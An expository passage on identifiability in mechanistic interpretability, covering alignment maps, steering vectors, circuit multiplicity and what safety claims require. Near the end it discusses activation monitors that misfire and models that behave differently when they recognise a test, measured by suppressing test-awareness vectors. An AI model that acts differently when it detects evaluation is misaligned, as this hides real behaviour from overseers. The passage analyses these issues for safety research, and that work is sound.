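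Suppose a graphics program draws images from two independent factors, size and brightness, which both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

*u*₁ = (size + brightness)/√2 and *u*₂ = (size − brightness)/√2.

The numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent and have the same normal distribution. A second program could draw them at random, convert them back into size and brightness, and produce the same images equally often. A feature that tracks only size is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the images, but it mixes *u*₁ and *u*₂ if the second program made them, because size equals (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2. We therefore cannot tell from the images which description is right.

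The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data do not help. A researcher needs labels, some indirect form of supervision, or assumptions about both the method and the data. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real images may have structure that favours one solution.

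In practice, though, Locatello and colleagues found little sign that the methods they tested could reliably disentangle the true factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors.

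Researchers can intervene on language models as well as observe them, which rules out many rival explanations. But several alignment maps, steering vectors or circuits can still fit the results of the same interventions.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs an alignment map, the function that translates activations into the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

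1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

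Suppose the addition network from earlier adds *a* and *b* first, but the hypothesis is that it adds *b* and *c* first. The activations on the base prompt (1, 2, 3) differ from those on every other prompt, so a flexible enough map can identify the prompt from them, compute 2 + 3 = 5, and store the 5 in a separate coordinate. The experimenter replaces the 5 with 11, the value of *b* + *c* on the source prompt (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 1 + 11 = 12. The reverse map only has to translate the new coordinates into activations that make the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network does output 12, even though it never adds *b* and *c* first, because the map did that addition.

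Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, with a single hypothesised variable for the order in which the names appear. The models were open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% in models of every size whose weights were still random. These models cannot do the task, so they don't meet the fifth assumption. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

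Flexible maps can also remove differences between layers that earlier tests found. In the puzzle about matching pairs of objects, DAS had found the two intermediate results in the first layer but not in the third. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues found them in all three layers. DAS's conclusion about where the network stores these results therefore depends on assuming that it stores them linearly.

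The exception was the algorithm whose intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, where IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Trained on only 1,000 examples, the map reached 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. Apparently the map could memorise the small set but lacked the capacity to memorise the large one.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, the maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore exposed a false result that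 testing on new sentences alone had not.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction by making generalisation central. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements any computation. They accept the theorem's consequence for a minimal notion of implementation, on which a network implements an algorithm if a map lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that implementation in this sense explains little unless it also helps to predict what the network will do in new situations.

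Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. Variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price-range question with prices in Turkish lira.

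Geiger and colleagues also mention that Sutter and colleagues found the maps hard to learn. This was true for the first-object algorithm, but for the sentences about names, flexible maps succeeded even on random models. Researchers therefore can't rely on this difficulty to rule out such maps, but they can test whether the maps generalise.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Steering vectors have a simpler ambiguity. Let *o*(*h*) be the logits, the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token. For a small steering strength α,

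*o*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + α*Jv*,

where *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each activation. If some vector *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, and steering with *v* + *v*₀ changes the output exactly as steering with *v* does. For instance, if a layer had three activations and the output depended only on the first two, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) would be equally good steering vectors. The vectors without effect form the null space of *J*, whose dimension is the number of activations minus the rank of *J*. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses this argument to prove that behaviour cannot determine a steering vector uniquely.

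The proof is correct if a null space exists, but it covers only changes small enough for the linear approximation. A vector must also lie in the null space on every prompt to be harmless in general. Since a model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of activations in a layer, *J* could have full rank and therefore no null space.

To show that the null space is large, the paper measures how much Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary over 200 prompts, and finds noticeable variation along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But variation is a poor guide to which directions affect the output. Activations barely vary along dormant directions, yet an intervention that moves activations along one can change the output.

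The main experiment compared steering with *v* to steering with *v* plus a random perpendicular vector, for five traits, including formality and sentiment. Classifiers scored the replies to 100 new prompts. The paper measures the difference with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treats anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average *d* was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B.

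Two interventions that do nothing would also get nearly identical scores, so the result is informative only if steering with *v* changed the scores. The paper plots the scores for strengths from 0 to 3 and states that steering reliably works, but it gives no effect size relative to no steering. A difference of 0.12 would be strong evidence that the two vectors are equivalent if *v* moved the scores by two standard deviations, but almost no evidence if *v* moved them by 0.15.

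A second experiment suggests that the steering was weak. It compares the usual difference in means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, these two vectors have a cosine of −0.54, so they point in partly opposite directions, but their scores differed by only 0.19. In the linear approximation, the second vector is −0.54 times the first plus 0.84 times a perpendicular vector of the same length. For both to have the same effect, the perpendicular vector would need 1.8 times the effect of the first, since −0.54 + 0.84 × 1.8 ≈ 1. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

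The signs of the vectors also suggest that they had no strong effect on the traits. A principal component has no natural sign, because the opposite vector describes the variation equally well. If steering worked, the choice of sign should often have decided whether a trait became stronger or weaker. The cosines were positive in seven comparisons and negative in three, yet the difference in scores was never above 0.26.

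Comparing the logits tests equivalence more directly, and the results count against it. The table shows how far steering moved the logits and how much further they moved when the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: added vector | Llama: steering | Llama: added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
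| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The added vector changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering did, whereas a vector mostly in the null space would hardly have changed them. The paper stresses that these changes are smaller than the distance between the logits under *v* and under a random vector, with a ratio of about 0.7 in Qwen. But that distance reflects both removing *v* and adding the random vector. If the two vectors have equally large, unrelated effects, the distance is √2 times the change from adding either one, which gives a ratio of 0.71 even without a null space.

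These experiments show that classifiers can give similar scores under different interventions, but they are weak evidence that different vectors steer a trait equally well. Experiments on refusal provide better evidence, because refusal visibly responds to steering and several clearly different directions change it.

Where a null space exists, the ambiguity is harmless for steering, since all the vectors have the same effect, but it can cause errors in monitoring. Suppose the first of two activations controls refusal, while the second does not affect it but rises with formal wording. Steering along (1, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same effect on refusal, but a monitor that reads the activations along (1, 1) would also respond to formal wording.

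### Many circuits in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of limited searches by using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*".

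They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 536 on average. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

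Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

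The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection are counted separately, and if a network stores the same result twice, both locations are correct. Some interpretations also conflict only because each neuron has to represent a yes-or-no variable. For example, a neuron that computes *A* + *B* can take the values 0, 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.5 it represents "*A* or *B*", and with a threshold of 1.5 it represents "*A* and *B*". Both descriptions fit, and "the sum of *A* and *B*" covers them.

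XOR is also an unusually hard case for telling explanations apart, because it has only four possible inputs. Once two explanations agree on all four, there are no other inputs to test them on. Researchers can always give a language model new prompts, which could separate explanations that agree on the first thousand. But nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a language model, so researchers usually don't know how many explanations still fit their test results.

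### What narrows the set

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones removes most of the freedom that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues relies on, since a rotation cannot look up a prompt and calculate the answer. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear representation, which supports the restriction. However, the restriction could cause researchers to miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. It also leaves the axes within a subspace undetermined, because replacing a whole two-dimensional subspace has the same effect whichever two perpendicular axes describe it. Linear maps also sometimes reached a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute to the result.

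Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active at a time, can select particular axes. Suppose two concepts usually occur separately. With one feature for each, a typical activation is (1, 0), and its absolute values sum to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the same activation to (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum to 1.41. Sparse autoencoders commonly penalise this sum, so the penalty favours the original axes.

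But if the two concepts nearly always occur together, a typical activation is (1, 1), with a sum of 2. On the rotated axes it becomes (1.41, 0), with a sum of 1.41. Sparsity now favours a feature that merges the concepts, such as one for "harmful and informal". Joshi and colleagues note that many sparse solutions can reach similar scores on the training objective, so a good score does not show that the features are the right ones. Choosing the smallest circuit has a similar weakness. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements a different algorithm.

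Paired texts add another kind of information. Suppose harm contributes a vector *a* to the activations and informality contributes a vector *b*. If every pair changes both concepts, but in varying proportions, the pairs identify only the plane that contains *a* and *b*. Sparse shift autoencoders therefore need pairs in which different small sets of concepts change. They still leave the order and scale of the concepts undetermined, which is usually harmless, but people have to name the concepts.

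Data from several sources can help if the confounding differs between them. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is *a* + 0.8*b* on one website and *a* + 0.2*b* on another. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6*b*, which reveals the direction of *b*. To find *a*, the researcher also needs to know how much of *b* to subtract, which they could estimate from labels for tone or by assuming that *a* and *b* are perpendicular. If both websites had the same mix of tone and harm, the second would add nothing. Similarly, more prompts shrink a null space only if they make the output sensitive to directions that did not matter before.

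Testing a candidate on fresh inputs doesn't require a theory of how the model stores concepts. The inputs should differ from the training data in the way that matters, as the new names did. The maps failed this test on the random model, but both the linear and the non-linear map passed on the trained model. The test also can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on every fresh input, and an explanation that has passed may still fail on the next kind of jailbreak.

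These restrictions work best together. For refusal, one could fit several candidate directions on matched pairs from different sources, then discard those that fail on a new type of request. More than one would probably remain.

### When a safety claim needs a unique variable

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what a developer wants to claim.

| Claim | What the evidence must establish |
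|---|---|
| Adding this vector makes the model refuse more often | The effect occurs on the relevant prompts. Any effective vector will do |
| This reading warns of harmful requests | The reading continues to track harm on new prompts. Several readings may qualify |
| Removing this variable has removed the dangerous behaviour | No other variable can produce the behaviour |
| The model refused because it recognised harm, and would do so for polite requests too | Tone and other rival explanations do not account for the refusal |

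The first two claims don't require a unique variable. The third requires more than a good candidate, because a single remaining route would make it false. For the fourth, the developer needs to rule out only the rivals that predict something different for polite requests.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. A linear classifier works equally well on any reversible linear mixture of the features, because its weights can adjust to compensate. Steering may need only the right subspace for a group of related concepts. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying the individual features.

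On the pragmatic view, these requirements are often unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues describe one version, in which an explanation only has to predict behaviour, let people control it or help them make decisions. Scientists sometimes accept rival accounts. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but predict the same motions. Nanda and colleagues, whose position Joshi and colleagues discuss, recommend judging interpretability methods by their performance on measurable tasks chosen as proxies for the real goal.

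When a developer can measure the outcome directly, there is a good case for using a vector without showing that it is the only one that fits the evidence. If the vector reduces harmful answers on a wide range of realistic attacks and leaves other replies unchanged, users are safer even if other vectors would have done the same. Identifiability guarantees also depend on assumptions, such as sufficiently varied pairs, that are hard to check in a large model. A developer with limited time may learn more from running another thousand test prompts than from trying to verify those assumptions.

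Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed there but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which did well on their original data but failed when the data changed. A developer who knows which assumption a result depends on also knows what to check before release. For instance, if harm and informality always changed together in the training pairs, polite harmful requests are an obvious case to test.

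This objection is strongest where safety claims concern situations that nobody can test, such as a model's behaviour when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. Even there, a developer does not need to identify the one true variable if all the candidates that survive testing lead to the same conclusion about the case in question. Suppose three vectors for awareness of testing separate new tests from real use equally well. If suppressing any of them leaves misbehaviour between 1% and 3%, the choice between them hardly matters. If the rates are 1%, 2% and 30%, reporting only the first would be misleading, and the developer should find out why the third differs so much.
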